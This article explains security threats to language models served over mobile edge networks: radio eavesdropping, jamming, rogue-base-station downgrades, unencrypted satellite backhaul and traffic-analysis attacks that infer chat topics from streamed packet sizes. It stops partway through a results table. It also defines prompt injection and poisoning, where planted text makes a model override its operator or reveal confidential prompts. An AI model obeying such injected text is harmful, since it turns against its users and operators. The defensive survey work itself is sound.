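# Security threats to language models served over mobile edge networks

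## How a language model is served over a mobile edge network

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes which piece of text is likely to come next, appends that piece, and repeats until the answer is complete. The big commercial models need far more memory and computing power than a phone has, so most run in cloud data centres. In *Mobile Edge Intelligence for Large Language Models*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual complaints about running models there: long delays, heavy use of network capacity, and private data held on distant machines.

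An LLM-enabled edge network is a mobile network in which a large language model (LLM) runs on servers near the users, who reach it by radio. These edge servers sit close to the base station or Wi-Fi access point. Moving the model from the cloud to an edge server changes where the computing happens and shortens the path behind the antenna. The radio link is there in both cases, because someone who uses a cloud chatbot on a phone also sends every prompt over the air.

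Four threats to such services come up often. Eavesdropping means intercepting prompts or responses, or learning about them from their transmission, without permission. Jamming means transmitting interference so that a receiver cannot decode the wanted signal. Prompt injection places instructions in the text a model processes for a request, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user or operator. Prompt poisoning corrupts stored material that feeds later prompts or training, such as a collection of documents the service searches, a cache, or the operator's standing instructions. Xie, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Wireless Security*, argue that these threats take a form in LLM-enabled edge networks that typical edge networks do not face. Whether they are right depends largely on easily overlooked details of the service, so this section follows a single prompt all the way through.

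### From phone to server and back

Suppose a user asks an assistant app whether a painkiller is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. The app puts the question, often with the earlier turns of the conversation, into a request, which it normally encrypts for the server. The phone's modem splits the data into blocks, adds a checksum and an error-correcting code to each, and transmits them in time slots the base station has assigned.

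A 5G base station can be one box or several. Michaelides, Lapawa and colleagues (2026) describe the newer, divided form in *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication*. A radio unit handles transmission, a distributed unit decodes the signal and decides who transmits when, and a central unit handles security and users moving between cells. The prompt then passes through the user plane function, a gateway that routes traffic out of the mobile network, before reaching the edge server. Operators who want short delays place the gateway and the half of the central unit that carries user data close to the users as well.

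The server first splits the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes and generates. The service usually adds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and may also add documents found by a search. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

The model then computes its answer in two phases, which *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt at once. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. In the decode phase, the model produces one token per pass. On each pass it feeds the latest token back in, reads the entire cache, chooses the next token and adds new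 entries to the cache. The probability of an answer y₁…y_T to a prompt x is the product of the terms P(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}), so every token depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it. A change to the prompt on its way to the model can therefore alter the whole answer, while a change to the answer on its way back alters only what the user sees, at least until the user's next message carries the altered text to the model.

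Processor speed limits prefill, which consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, while memory speed limits decoding, which does little arithmetic per step but reads a lot of memory. The cache also grows with every turn of the conversation. In the basic design it takes 2 × L × d × b bytes per token, for L layers, vectors of d numbers, and b bytes per number. With 32 layers, 4,096 numbers and 2 bytes, that is about half a megabyte per token, or a gigabyte for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. Many recent models need considerably less because they share keys and values between parts of a layer. The weights take up even more memory. Chen and colleagues estimate that a model of 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 gigabytes before any cache, more than an 80-gigabyte data-centre chip can hold. A single edge server therefore tends to suit smaller or compressed models.

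Most services stream their responses, sending them to the user token by token, or in small groups of tokens, as the model generates them. On the radio link, a streamed response is a series of small packets, spaced roughly by the pace of generation. Chen and colleagues point out that fading and interference disturb this spacing. If the user moves into another cell, the network may also have to transfer the cache and the conversation to a different server.

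Some designs use split inference, which runs some layers of the model on the device and the rest on the edge server, and sends intermediate values between them. One arrangement that Chen and colleagues review keeps the first and last layers on the device and the middle ones elsewhere, so that neither the prompt nor the answer crosses the network as text. Sending intermediate values takes much more bandwidth than sending text. A token of English text is about four characters, or four bytes, while the same token as a vector of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each takes 8,192 bytes. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore grows from a few kilobytes to about 8 megabytes, which takes most of a second to send on an 80 megabit-per-second uplink. For split inference in robots, Qu and colleagues quote a range of 80 megabits to 12 gigabits per second from the mobile standards body 3GPP.

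### Which edge deployments exist in 2026

Operators are pursuing two designs. The first, AI-RAN, uses the same processors for AI work and for radio work in the radio access network (RAN), which consists of base stations and their controllers. These processors sit at or near the cell site. The second, an AI grid, puts AI servers in the operator's larger buildings, such as switching offices and regional data centres. Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA Vision for the Future of Telcos Intelligent Distributed Sovereign* describes the cost of AI hardware at thousands of cell sites as hard to justify, although SoftBank in Japan and SK Telecom in South Korea are trying.

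Of the two, AI grids are closer to practical use, and so far they run mostly over wired networks. Atri's *NVIDIA, Telecom Leaders Build AI Grids to Optimize Inference on Distributed Networks*, a March 2026 post from the company that sells the chips, covers six operators. The US cable company Comcast has tested conversational agents from Personal AI, which runs small language models close to users with end-to-end delays below 500 milliseconds. Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, is extending its AI service across more than 4,400 locations. The first use at Spectrum, another cable company, is rendering graphics for media production.

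The mobile operators on the list mostly run applications other than chat. AT&T's grid serves connected devices, and its leading example is public-safety video analysis. Fierce Network's *AT&T, Cisco put AI Grid to work at the network edge* reported live uses on the streets of Dallas. AT&T has ruled out graphics processors at cell sites for now, according to ABI Research, and runs its models in regional data centres. T-Mobile's developers are piloting smart-city, industrial and retail applications. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison in Indonesia comes closest to serving a language model to mobile users. It is linking edge and AI-RAN sites to run Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian-language AI platform. Atri describes that grid as still under construction.

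Operators are running trials at the cell site itself. According to NVIDIA, SoftBank ran AI applications over a live outdoor AI-RAN network. TahawulTech reported that SoftBank and Nokia also demonstrated other companies' AI tasks running on spare capacity in such hardware. Blackman (2026) reported in *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* that Orange was preparing a live test of the radio side but was still exploring whether to share the computing power with AI workloads. According to a July 2026 headline in Mobile Europe, Nokia's first commercial AI-RAN is due in 2027. In October, Blackman (2026), in *Telcos doing telco things*, called the business case for turning networks into AI infrastructure hazy.

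Serving a language model to phone users from a regional site is an early commercial possibility, while serving one from the foot of the mast is still a proposal or a trial. Research papers tend to assume the server is at the mast. For instance, the simulated case study in Xie and colleagues places the user, the edge server and the attacker in a square 50 metres on a side. A more distant server leaves more of the route to protect, and each kind of protection covers only part of that route.

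### What protects the data, and how far

| Protection | Begins | Ends | In use for prompts and responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums and retransmission | Sender's radio | Receiver at the other end of the same radio link | Always |
| 5G encryption | Phone | Central unit of the base station | Optional |
| 5G integrity protection | Phone | Central unit of the base station | Optional |
| IPsec inside the operator's network | One network component | The next component, up to the gateway | Optional |
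| Wi-Fi encryption | Device | Access point | Yes on protected networks, usually not on open ones |
| TLS | App on the phone | Server that holds the service's private key | The service decides |

Checksums guard against accidental errors. The sender computes a short number from each block of data. In 5G, the receiver first uses an error-correcting code to repair what it can, then computes the number again. If the two numbers differ, the receiver rejects the block and the sender transmits it again. The 5G checksum has 16 bits for small blocks, so a randomly scrambled block passes about once in 65,000 cases. Larger blocks have a 24-bit checksum, which reduces this to about once in 17 million. When repeated attempts fail, higher-layer software usually detects the missing data and requests it again. Computing a checksum requires no secret, so an attacker can also compute a valid one for a false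 block.

5G cryptography protects the radio link between the phone and the base station. Encryption hides the content, and integrity protection adds a keyed code that exposes any change. ETSI's *TS 133 501 V18.7.0* (2024), the European edition of 3GPP's security specification, requires phones and base stations to support both for user data but makes using them optional. The base station switches them on according to a policy it receives from the core network. The specification says operators should use encryption wherever regulations permit, but notes that integrity protection makes packets larger and adds processing at both ends. For signalling, the messages that the phone and network use to manage the connection, integrity protection is compulsory with a few listed exceptions.

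A network can thus encrypt a prompt without protecting its integrity, which can let an attacker alter it. The 5G ciphers combine the message bit by bit with a secret stream of bits, so flipping one encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted message. An attacker between the phone and the base station who can guess what a message contains at a given position can change it there without learning the key. 5G also permits NEA0, an encryption algorithm that leaves the message unencrypted.

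Radio protection ends at the base station. *Assessing the Latency of Network Layer Security in 5G Networks*, a 2025 paper, explains that user data travels unprotected from the radio network to the gateway unless the operator adds IPsec, a protocol that encrypts traffic between two network nodes, or the application encrypts the data itself. Operators may omit IPsec where the equipment is in a secure environment. An equipment manufacturer told Michaelides and colleagues that traditional 5G deployments typically leave the optional controls off because of concerns about bandwidth and bottlenecks, while divided base stations almost always use them because their parts are spread across sites that nobody can guard. This account comes from one unnamed company and does not distinguish between the optional controls, so it does not show how many public networks leave the radio link itself unencrypted.

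Wi-Fi protects traffic in an equivalent way over a shorter distance. Its current security schemes, WPA2 and WPA3, encrypt each frame between the device and the access point and attach a keyed integrity code. An open network in a café normally does neither. On a WPA2 network with a shared password, another guest who records the exchange when a device joins can derive that device's key. WPA3 prevents this. Under both schemes, the protection stops at the access point, whose owner can read any traffic that isn't encrypted some other way.

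TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser) is the only layer in the table that spans the whole route. The app and the server agree on keys, and every record they exchange carries an integrity code. If even one bit is altered, the receiver rejects the record and drops the connection. This protection works whether or not the radio link is encrypted. But TLS ends at the machine that holds the service's private key. If that machine is a gateway in front of the model's server, the connection between them needs its own protection. In either case, the model processes unencrypted text. TLS also leaves the size and timing of packets largely visible.

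Xie and colleagues suggest that some services will weaken encryption because it slows down applications that cannot tolerate delay. Michaelides and colleagues measured this delay by sending 20,000 messages of 1,024 bytes over a test network whose components all ran as software containers on one computer. They found that IPsec between the distributed and central units added about 120 microseconds per round trip. If the whole user-data route were protected, cryptography alone could add more than one millisecond, which is a real obstacle for industrial systems that aim for a total delay of one millisecond. An extra millisecond matters little for a voice assistant, since Qu and colleagues cite 200 milliseconds as the point at which people notice a delay. The temptation to switch off encryption therefore looks much stronger for machine control than for conversation.

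### Where an attacker can stand

A passive radio listener eavesdrops with an antenna and transmits nothing, so the victim has no signal to detect. If neither the link nor the application is encrypted, the listener can read prompts and responses directly. If either is encrypted, the listener can still observe when packets pass and roughly how big they are. Packet timing and size are examples of side channels, which are indirect signals that reveal protected information. Electromagnetic emissions are another example, and an attacker who uses an antenna near the edge server to pick up stray emissions from its processors is also a passive listener.

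A jammer transmits interference to lower the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), the received power of the wanted signal divided by the combined power of interference and noise, until the receiver can no longer decode the signal. Encryption does not prevent this, because the jammer does not need to read the signal. Simple jammers transmit continuously, while more selective ones transmit only at particular moments.

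An on-path attacker sits between the user and the server and can observe and change traffic. NIST, the US standards institute, describes two versions in a draft about mobile networks. In one, the attacker intercepts messages between a legitimate radio network and the core. In the other, a false base station tricks a phone into connecting and controls its messages before sending them on. NIST's example comes from 4G, where the phone sends its first registration message unencrypted. A hostile Wi-Fi access point or a compromised router gives an attacker similar access. The attacker can eavesdrop, and can drop or delay packets even if they are encrypted. The attacker can rewrite a prompt, which would be prompt injection over the network, only if neither the link nor TLS checks the integrity of the data.

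An attacker in the last position needs no access to the network. They write something that the model will later read, such as a web page, an e-mail, a product review or a document in a shared folder. The service fetches it through its normal channels and encrypts it in transit. If the text contains instructions meant for the model, the attack is called prompt injection. If the text is saved in a store that many later requests draw on, the attack is called prompt poisoning, and it can take effect long after the attacker wrote the text. The supplier of the content can also be another model. In *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, a survey of edge systems in which several models cooperate, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that the compromised output of one model can become the malicious input of the next.

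Users can also attack the model by typing instructions that override the operator's. Anyone who can write to the edge server's storage can poison its contents directly. An attacker could get this access by stealing a password or physically opening the server.

Xie and colleagues locate the weaknesses somewhat differently. Their summary table places the weakness behind both prompt injection and prompt poisoning in mobile devices and wireless links, and does not list the edge server for either. Their text, however, defines poisoning as the insertion of malicious content into training data and retrieval corpora, which an attacker can reach without access to the wireless link. Protecting the link can therefore stop an on-path attacker, but not a malicious document submitted through normal channels.

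### The ordinary edge, and five claimed differences

Edge computing is older than language models. For example, a camera can send video frames to a nearby server that counts cars, and a vibration sensor can send readings to a server that checks whether a bearing is wearing out. These services use the same radio links and optional protections as language models served at the edge, and they have long faced eavesdroppers, jammers and false base stations.

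*Security evaluation of 6G-oriented and O-RAN networks through targeted attacks*, a 2026 paper, describes an interception on a 5G test network. The experimenters connected an electric-vehicle charger to the network, which they had set to the null algorithm NEA0 to imitate an unencrypted private 5G network. Once a malicious component was in the radio network, they extracted the charger's packets and used an ordinary traffic-analysis program to read the full content of its messages to the management system, including the one that starts a charging transaction. The experiment did not involve a language model.

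For industrial traffic, alteration is usually a greater worry than interception, because a forged temperature reading can stop a production line while a stolen one reveals little. *Secure Integration of 5G in Industrial Networks* (2024) calls encryption important but less critical in that setting. It still recommends turning on both encryption and integrity protection, noting that radio waves are much easier to intercept than signals on a wire. Jamming an ordinary edge service freezes the video or leaves gaps in the sensor record. An attacker can also supply misleading input, for example by altering a road sign to fool the program that classifies the camera's pictures.

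Edge equipment can be exposed to physical attack because some of it is installed in street cabinets and on rooftops rather than in guarded halls. ETSI's specification therefore requires physical protection for any part of a base station that stores or processes user data in readable form. This requirement covers only the base station, so an AI server in the same cabinet needs its own safeguards.

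Even before security enters, language models behave differently from the neural networks that ordinary edge services run. Chen and colleagues contrast a conventional network, which typically makes one pass over an input of fixed size, with a language model, which makes a pass for every token, keeps a growing cache between passes, and produces an answer whose length nobody knows in advance. Xie and colleagues go further and claim differences in the threats themselves. They make the case in support of a proposal to hide both the transmissions and the computation from attackers, and it comes down to five claims:

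1. The traffic is rich in meaning. Prompts and responses often contain personal identities, intellectual property and other sensitive context, so an intercepted message exposes more than raw data would.

2. Conversations continue over many turns. An eavesdropper who catches only fragments can piece them together into a coherent picture of what the user is doing, which raises the threat above that of ordinary data leakage.

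3. Interference can change meaning. Traditional jamming causes data loss, whereas bit errors in a prompt could alter a critical word. Their example is a "do not" that arrives as "do" and triggers an unsafe response. Since the model generates its answer token by token, well-timed bursts of interference could also cut off or alter part of a response without disrupting the whole transmission. They call this a semantic denial of service attack.

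4. The model obeys text in its input. It follows instructions by design, and an attacker can exploit that ability with innocuous-looking text that overrides the operator's settings, draws out confidential prompts or skews the answers.

5. Heavy computation emits detectable signals. Running billions of parameters takes intense and prolonged processing, and the electromagnetic emissions from the hardware could show an attacker that the model is at work, which operations it is performing, or even what kind of data it is processing. Xie and colleagues describe such leakage as rare in typical communication systems.

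## Reading prompts and responses off the radio link

Prompts and responses may well reveal more than sensor readings do, as Xie and colleagues argue, but only to an attacker who can read them. Intercepting content means recovering the text itself, such as a question about a painkiller or the answer to it. Inferring information from the size and timing of encrypted packets is a different attack with different defences.

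A listener can read a prompt off the air only if three conditions hold. The signal must reach the listener's antenna strongly enough to decode. The link's encryption must be missing, broken or switched off, unless the listener can tap the traffic beyond the point where that encryption ends. The app must also have sent the prompt without TLS, which keeps the text encrypted as far as the service's server whatever happens on the radio link. When someone asks the painkiller question over open café Wi-Fi, a listener at the next table can read it if the app uses plain HTTP, the unencrypted web protocol, but with TLS the listener instead learns which server the phone is talking to and sees a pattern of packets.

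The cryptography itself can also have flaws. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public.

### Receiving the signal

Wi-Fi is the easy case. Access points mostly transmit in all directions, the headers of Wi-Fi frames travel unencrypted, and cheap adapters can record everything on a channel. Mobile networks are harder and more expensive to listen to. Mansour Bahar, Alayón Glazunov and Duvignau (2025), in *How Feasible are Passive Network Attacks on 5G Networks and Beyond?*, give indicative prices for the radio equipment:

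| What the listener records | Example equipment | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi traffic | USB adapter | $65 |
| 4G scheduling messages | Entry-level or mid-range software radio | $540 or $2,387 |
| Some 5G control channels, below 6 GHz | Mid-range software radio | $2,387 |
| A full 100 MHz 5G carrier, below 6 GHz | High-end software radio | $14,107 or $20,826 |
| A 5G carrier in the millimetre-wave bands | High-end software radio and frequency converter | $33,020 plus the converter |

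A software radio is a receiver that a computer program can set up for different wireless systems. Recording a full 100 MHz carrier produces about 490 megabytes of data per second for each antenna, so long recordings need a lot of storage.

Mansour Bahar and colleagues reviewed 44 published attacks, almost all of them passive, and asked whether an outsider could repeat each one on 5G. Most identify an app, a website, a device or a location, but do not recover text. The review is still relevant because a listener who wants text has to overcome the same obstacles on 5G.

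The first obstacle is beamforming. A 5G base station with many antennas can concentrate its signal towards the phone it is serving, which weakens the signal elsewhere. How much this hampers a listener depends on where everyone is. Mansour Bahar and colleagues break the gap between the eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio and the user's into four differences, all in decibels:

SNR_eavesdropper − SNR_user = B + A + L + N

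B is how much stronger the beam is towards the eavesdropper than towards the user, A is how much more gain the eavesdropper's antenna has, L is how much less the signal weakens on its way to the eavesdropper, and N is how much less noise the eavesdropper's receiver has. Any of the four can be negative. For example, an eavesdropper might be in a side lobe, one of the weaker beams an antenna array produces, 13 decibels below the peak. If the eavesdropper has a clear view of the base station and is at a quarter of the user's distance from it, the shorter path makes up 12 of those decibels. An antenna with 6 decibels more gain than the phone's then gives the eavesdropper a 5-decibel advantage over the user. Reflections off buildings can also carry the main beam to someone well away from its path.

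The base station's beam also leaves prompts unprotected, because they travel in the other direction. Phones can form beams too, mainly at millimetre-wave frequencies, but they have fewer antennas and generally spread their signal more widely, so a listener near the user may receive prompts quite well. Crosshair, one of the attacks in the review, intercepts the phone's signal for this reason, avoiding the base station's beam.

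Next, the listener has to work out which transmissions belong to which phone. The base station announces each transmission in a short control message and combines the message's checksum with a 16-bit temporary identity for the phone. Mansour Bahar and colleagues explain that the listener can compute the checksum, compare it with the received one and obtain the identity in a single step, without trying all 65,536 possibilities. A garbled message also yields a 16-bit number, so the listener has to separate real identities from false ones, for example by checking which ones recur. Researchers have built two tools that decode these control messages on 5G networks, but both needed extensive manual calibration. A network can prevent a listener from obtaining the identity in a single step by also scrambling the control message with it.

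A passive listener cannot read a prompt if the operator has switched on 5G encryption. The encryption covers the user's packets but not the control messages or some of the headers around the packets, so sizes and timing remain visible. Mansour Bahar and colleagues know of no passive way to bypass it. They describe two attacks that are not strictly passive, in which they say a relay between the phone and the network decrypts the link. One identified which of 40 apps a person was using with 99 per cent accuracy.

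The review classes ten of the 44 attacks as demonstrated on 5G with special equipment and considerable effort. It puts none in the easiest class, which would need only ordinary hardware and ready-made software. Mansour Bahar and colleagues still do not call passive attacks on 5G infeasible in general, because an attacker can choose a better position or antenna and much of the signalling remains readable. Protecting the text of a prompt depends far more on the operator's decision about encryption than on the beam.

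### Rogue base stations and downgrades

An attacker who cannot break the encryption can try to move the phone to a connection with weaker encryption or none. This requires a rogue base station, a transmitter that imitates the operator's. In *5G-Shark*, Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2026) built one from open-source software, a software radio and a small computer, and tested it on their own phones while the phones were connected to commercial 5G networks.

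An idle phone picks its own cell, partly based on priorities that base stations broadcast without authentication. The rogue station copied the operator's network codes and used the frequency with the highest priority, so it did not have to overpower the real cell's signal. It needed about a minute to capture and release the idle phones in range. One operator gave all its frequencies top priority, so the experimenters had to weaken its genuine signal with shielding such as aluminium foil.

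The rogue station lacks the secret key on the SIM card, so it cannot complete the 5G login. But a phone will act on a rejection message that arrives before login. Most of the rejection codes that Lasierra and colleagues tried sent a Samsung Galaxy S23 back to the operator's 4G-based network. A few left it on 3G with no data service, and others froze its modem or made it retry repeatedly.

Moving a phone to 4G only partly helps an eavesdropper, because the phone is still on a genuine network that can encrypt its data. The phone does lose the concealment of its subscriber's identity. It also loses integrity protection for user data, which 4G does not have, according to *Secure Integration of 5G in Industrial Networks*, but that helps an attacker who wants to change a prompt more than one who wants to read it.

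To read the prompt, the attacker also has to get around the encryption. Lasierra and colleagues describe two experiments in which Karakoc and colleagues did this in 2023, though only in a laboratory. One moved a phone from 5G down to 2G, where the network does not have to prove its identity to the phone, so a rogue station can carry the traffic itself, unencrypted. Video would hardly work over such a slow connection, but a text conversation would. In the other, the attackers told the network that the phone supported no encryption, and the network opened an unencrypted 5G data session.

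Xu, Loscri and Rouvoy (2025), in *Integrity Under Siege*, cite reports of null encryption, a setting that leaves messages readable, in commercial 5G networks. They are discussing signalling between the phone and the core network, so this does not show that operators leave prompts unencrypted. They also point out that HTTPS (HTTP carried inside TLS) limits what a rogue station can gain, because the browser or app checks the server's certificate. However, some traffic still travels without HTTPS, and people sometimes click past the browser's warning.

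### Satellite links

The clearest recent case of people reading mobile users' data off the air involves satellite links. Some remote base stations use a satellite for backhaul, the connection to the rest of the operator's network. The phone's radio encryption normally ends at the base station, so the satellite link needs its own encryption.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Look Up*, checked whether satellite links were encrypted. They put a 110-centimetre television dish on a university roof in San Diego, with a motor to turn it and a tuner card to record the signal, for about $650 in parts. In August 2024 they scanned the 39 geostationary satellites they could receive, which stay above fixed points on the equator, and recorded three to ten minutes from each of 411 transponders, the satellites' relay channels. Decoding the signals into readable packets was difficult because equipment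 makers use their own undocumented formats. Half of the links contained unencrypted internet traffic.

Three satellite beams carried unencrypted traffic for T-Mobile's remote cell towers. In nine hours of recording, Zhang and colleagues saw the phone numbers of 2,711 users, along with text messages, call audio and internet traffic. Some of this traffic went through IPsec, but with the cipher set to null. A beam used by AT&T Mexico exposed internet traffic, signalling, secret keys and, in half an hour, 710 phone numbers. It did not expose call audio or text messages. T-Mobile turned on encryption after the team reported the problem.

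A chatbot's answer sent over one of these links would have been as readable as the text messages if it used plain HTTP, but not if it used TLS. *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites* (2025), the same team's summary for the public, reports that users' devices had encrypted nearly all web browsing with TLS or QUIC, a newer protocol with encryption built in. The dish received only the traffic going out to the remote towers, so it could have picked up answers but not prompts, although answers often restate the question.

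A model server at the foot of a remote mast could answer prompts without sending anything over the satellite. Most operators prefer to put the server in a regional data centre, which would leave both prompt and response with only whatever protection the backhaul has. These results apply only to geostationary satellites. The team did not study low-orbit systems such as Starlink. It understands that those links are encrypted but has not checked.

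### Do model services use TLS?

Many self-hosted language model services do not encrypt their connections. In April 2025, Hou, Han and colleagues searched an index of internet-connected machines for *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) and found 320,102 services running on 15 common tools for language models and related work. Of these, 129,811 (just over 40 per cent) were reachable over plain HTTP. Nearly half ran Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, and more than 32,000 services on Ollama's usual port had no TLS. In a sample of 384 Ollama services they tested, 57 per cent responded to text-generation requests without requiring a password.

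These figures count general-purpose software such as Jupyter notebooks as well as chat services. They cover only machines that anyone on the internet can reach, so a server behind a mobile operator's gateway would not appear in them. An open HTTP port also does not prove that anybody sends prompts to it by radio.

SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that the security firms SentinelOne and Censys counted these hosts over 293 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* places 32 per cent of them on telecom and residential networks. Some of their owners probably use them from a phone while out. If they connect over plain HTTP, their prompts cross the radio link and every network behind it as readable text unless something else encrypts them.

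Published apps seem to do better at encrypting their traffic. In *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025), testers were able to run 13 of 16 apps and examine their traffic. Three of the 13 initially failed the check for unencrypted data, but closer inspection showed that they also used HTTPS.

The iPhone app of the Chinese model developer DeepSeek sent some registration and device data over the internet unencrypted, according to the mobile security company NowSecure (2025). Krebs on Security (2025) quoted NowSecure's explanation that the app had turned off the iOS feature that blocks unencrypted connections. The finding did not concern prompts, but with that feature off, iOS would not have stopped a programming mistake from exposing them in the same way.

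### What encryption costs

Weakening encryption saves little time in a text conversation, though Xie and colleagues expect some services to weaken it for speed. A model that generates 75 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, produces 300 bytes of text per second. Michaelides and colleagues measured AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also protects integrity, at 6 to 6.5 gigabytes per second on a laptop processor, which is about 20 million times faster than the text arrives. Even a phone a thousand times slower than the laptop would be 20,000 times faster than it needs to be.

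Streaming makes encryption less efficient if the server sends each token separately. TLS 1.3, the current version, then adds 22 bytes to each four-byte token, or about 1,650 bytes per second at the same pace. This overhead is several times the size of the text but a tiny fraction of what a mobile connection carries.

Setting up the connection takes longer than encrypting the text. TLS 1.3 normally needs one extra round trip before the first prompt. On the test network that Michaelides and colleagues built, a round trip without security took 11 to 12 milliseconds, too short for a user to notice. An app can keep the connection open so later prompts avoid the extra round trip.

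Michaelides and colleagues also compared 5G integrity protection alone with integrity protection plus encryption, and measured no difference in delay. An operator that already uses integrity protection therefore saves no time by leaving encryption off. The researchers attribute most of the added delay to 5G's own algorithms, which perform the two steps one after the other, and suggest replacing them with combined ciphers such as AES-GCM.

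Split inference sends much more data, but encryption only has to run as fast as the radio link. An uplink of 80 megabits per second carries 10 megabytes per second, about a six-hundredth of the laptop's encryption speed. A modern phone should handle that, though a small battery-powered sensor might struggle. Skipping encryption is easier to justify on satellite links, where Zhang and colleagues mention scarce bandwidth, limited power at remote sites and extra licence fees.

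### Secrecy from the radio channel itself

Xie and colleagues list physical-layer security beside encryption as a defence against eavesdropping. It uses the properties of the radio channel, instead of a key, to keep the content secret. The idea is to send information at a rate that the user can decode and the eavesdropper cannot. The highest rate at which this works is the secrecy rate:

R_s = max(0, log₂(1 + SNR_user) − log₂(1 + SNR_eavesdropper))

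The signal-to-noise ratios are plain ratios, not decibels. Each logarithm is the capacity of a channel, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, in bits per second per hertz of bandwidth.

Suppose the user has an SNR of 15 and the eavesdropper an SNR of 3. The user's capacity is log₂ 16 = 4 and the eavesdropper's is log₂ 4 = 2, so the secrecy rate is 2 bits per second per hertz. Over a channel 1 megahertz wide, the sender could transmit 2 megabits of secret data per second, using a suitable code that mixes the message with an equal amount of random data. The user has enough capacity to decode both and discard the random data. The eavesdropper has only enough capacity for the random data, which hides the message.

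Suppose the eavesdropper moves to half the user's distance from the transmitter, with a clear view and an equally good receiver. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so the eavesdropper's SNR becomes 60. The difference is log₂ 16 − log₂ 61, or about −1.9, so the secrecy rate is zero. More transmission power does not help, because it raises both SNRs. Even in the first example, where the user has the advantage, unlimited power would raise the rate only from 2 to log₂(15/3), about 2.3.

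Text has an advantage because it needs so little capacity. A stream of 400 bytes per second over the same 1 megahertz channel requires a secrecy rate of only 0.0032. In theory, a user with an SNR of 15 could receive it secretly even if the eavesdropper's SNR were 14.9. If the eavesdropper's SNR were 15 or higher, the channel couldn't carry any data secretly.

The sender can try to give the user a better signal than a listener gets, by aiming a beam at the user or transmitting noise towards everyone else. But a passive listener reveals neither its position nor the quality of its antenna, so the sender usually cannot know whether the secrecy rate is 2 or zero. The same side lobes, reflections and high-gain antennas that help someone record 5G signals also reduce the secrecy rate, whereas the protection from a cipher does not depend on where the listener is. Xie and colleagues themselves regard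 physical-layer security as insufficient, because an attacker could also learn about the data from the server's energy use and other side channels. Physical-layer security also ends at the base station's antenna, so an unencrypted satellite backhaul would remain just as easy to read.

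## Inferring conversations from encrypted traffic

TLS hides the text of a message but leaves its size and timing visible. Like the 5G ciphers, those that TLS normally uses combine the text with an equally long stream of secret bits, so the encrypted size is easy to predict:

encrypted size = text size + constant

TLS 1.3 lets the sender add padding to disguise the length of the text, but does not require it. Encryption also does not hide the timing, because the server sends each piece of text as soon as it is ready.

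When a server sends an answer all at once, an eavesdropper learns its total length and how long it took. Streaming reveals much more. If each packet carries one token, a 300-token answer reveals 300 packet sizes and the 299 time gaps between packets.

### From token lengths to packet sizes

On DeepSeek's web chatbot, each packet contained one token and 102 bytes of fixed data, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NETECHO*. Suppose an assistant that streams in the same way answers the painkiller question with "Take it with food". Tokens usually include the space before a word, so the packets look like this:

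| Token | Characters, with any space | Packet size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Take | 4 | 106 |
| it | 3 | 105 |
| with | 5 | 107 |
| food | 5 | 107 |

The listener subtracts 102 from each size and gets 4, 3, 5, 5. "Stop it this week" has the same four lengths and gives the opposite advice, so the listener learns very little from four packets. A longer answer is easier to infer because every sentence has to match its lengths and make sense alongside the others.

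DeepSeek's API put up to three tokens in a packet and added 264 bytes of fixed data for each token. An 804-byte packet therefore held three tokens totaling 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters. From the packet's size, a listener can work out the number of tokens and their combined length, but not the length of each token.

In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky developed an attack that worked out token lengths from encrypted packets and gave them to a language model trained to write plausible sentences that fit those lengths (McDonald and Bar Or, *Whisper Leak*, 2025). Cloudflare responded by adding a string of random length to each streamed token. OpenAI's API now packs a varying number of tokens into each packet, which broke the original attack there, according to Zhang, Wu and colleagues.

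### Recognising one topic among thousands

McDonald and Bar Or gave the listener an easier task, to tell whether a conversation is about one particular topic. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question. They sent each of 28 commercial models every phrasing 100 times and 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random to make each query unique, so that the providers' caches could not distort the timing.

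The researchers kept only the sizes of the TLS records in the encrypted responses and the time gaps between them. They trained three kinds of classifier on this data: a set of decision trees, a recurrent neural network, and a small language model adapted to read sizes and gaps instead of words. They held back 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic in wordings that were not in the training data.

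They measure success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Recall is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall, and AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent, while guessing scores about 50 per cent here because nearly half the conversations were about money laundering.

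McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98 per cent. Their detailed results show 12 above 98 per cent, one at 98.0 and four between 97.1 and 97.8, so fewer models exceeded 98 per cent than they report, but the attack was about as effective. The table lists a selection of the models, including the more resistant ones.

| Model and provider | Estimated tokens per packet | Best AUPRC | Projected precision at 20% recall |
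|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% |
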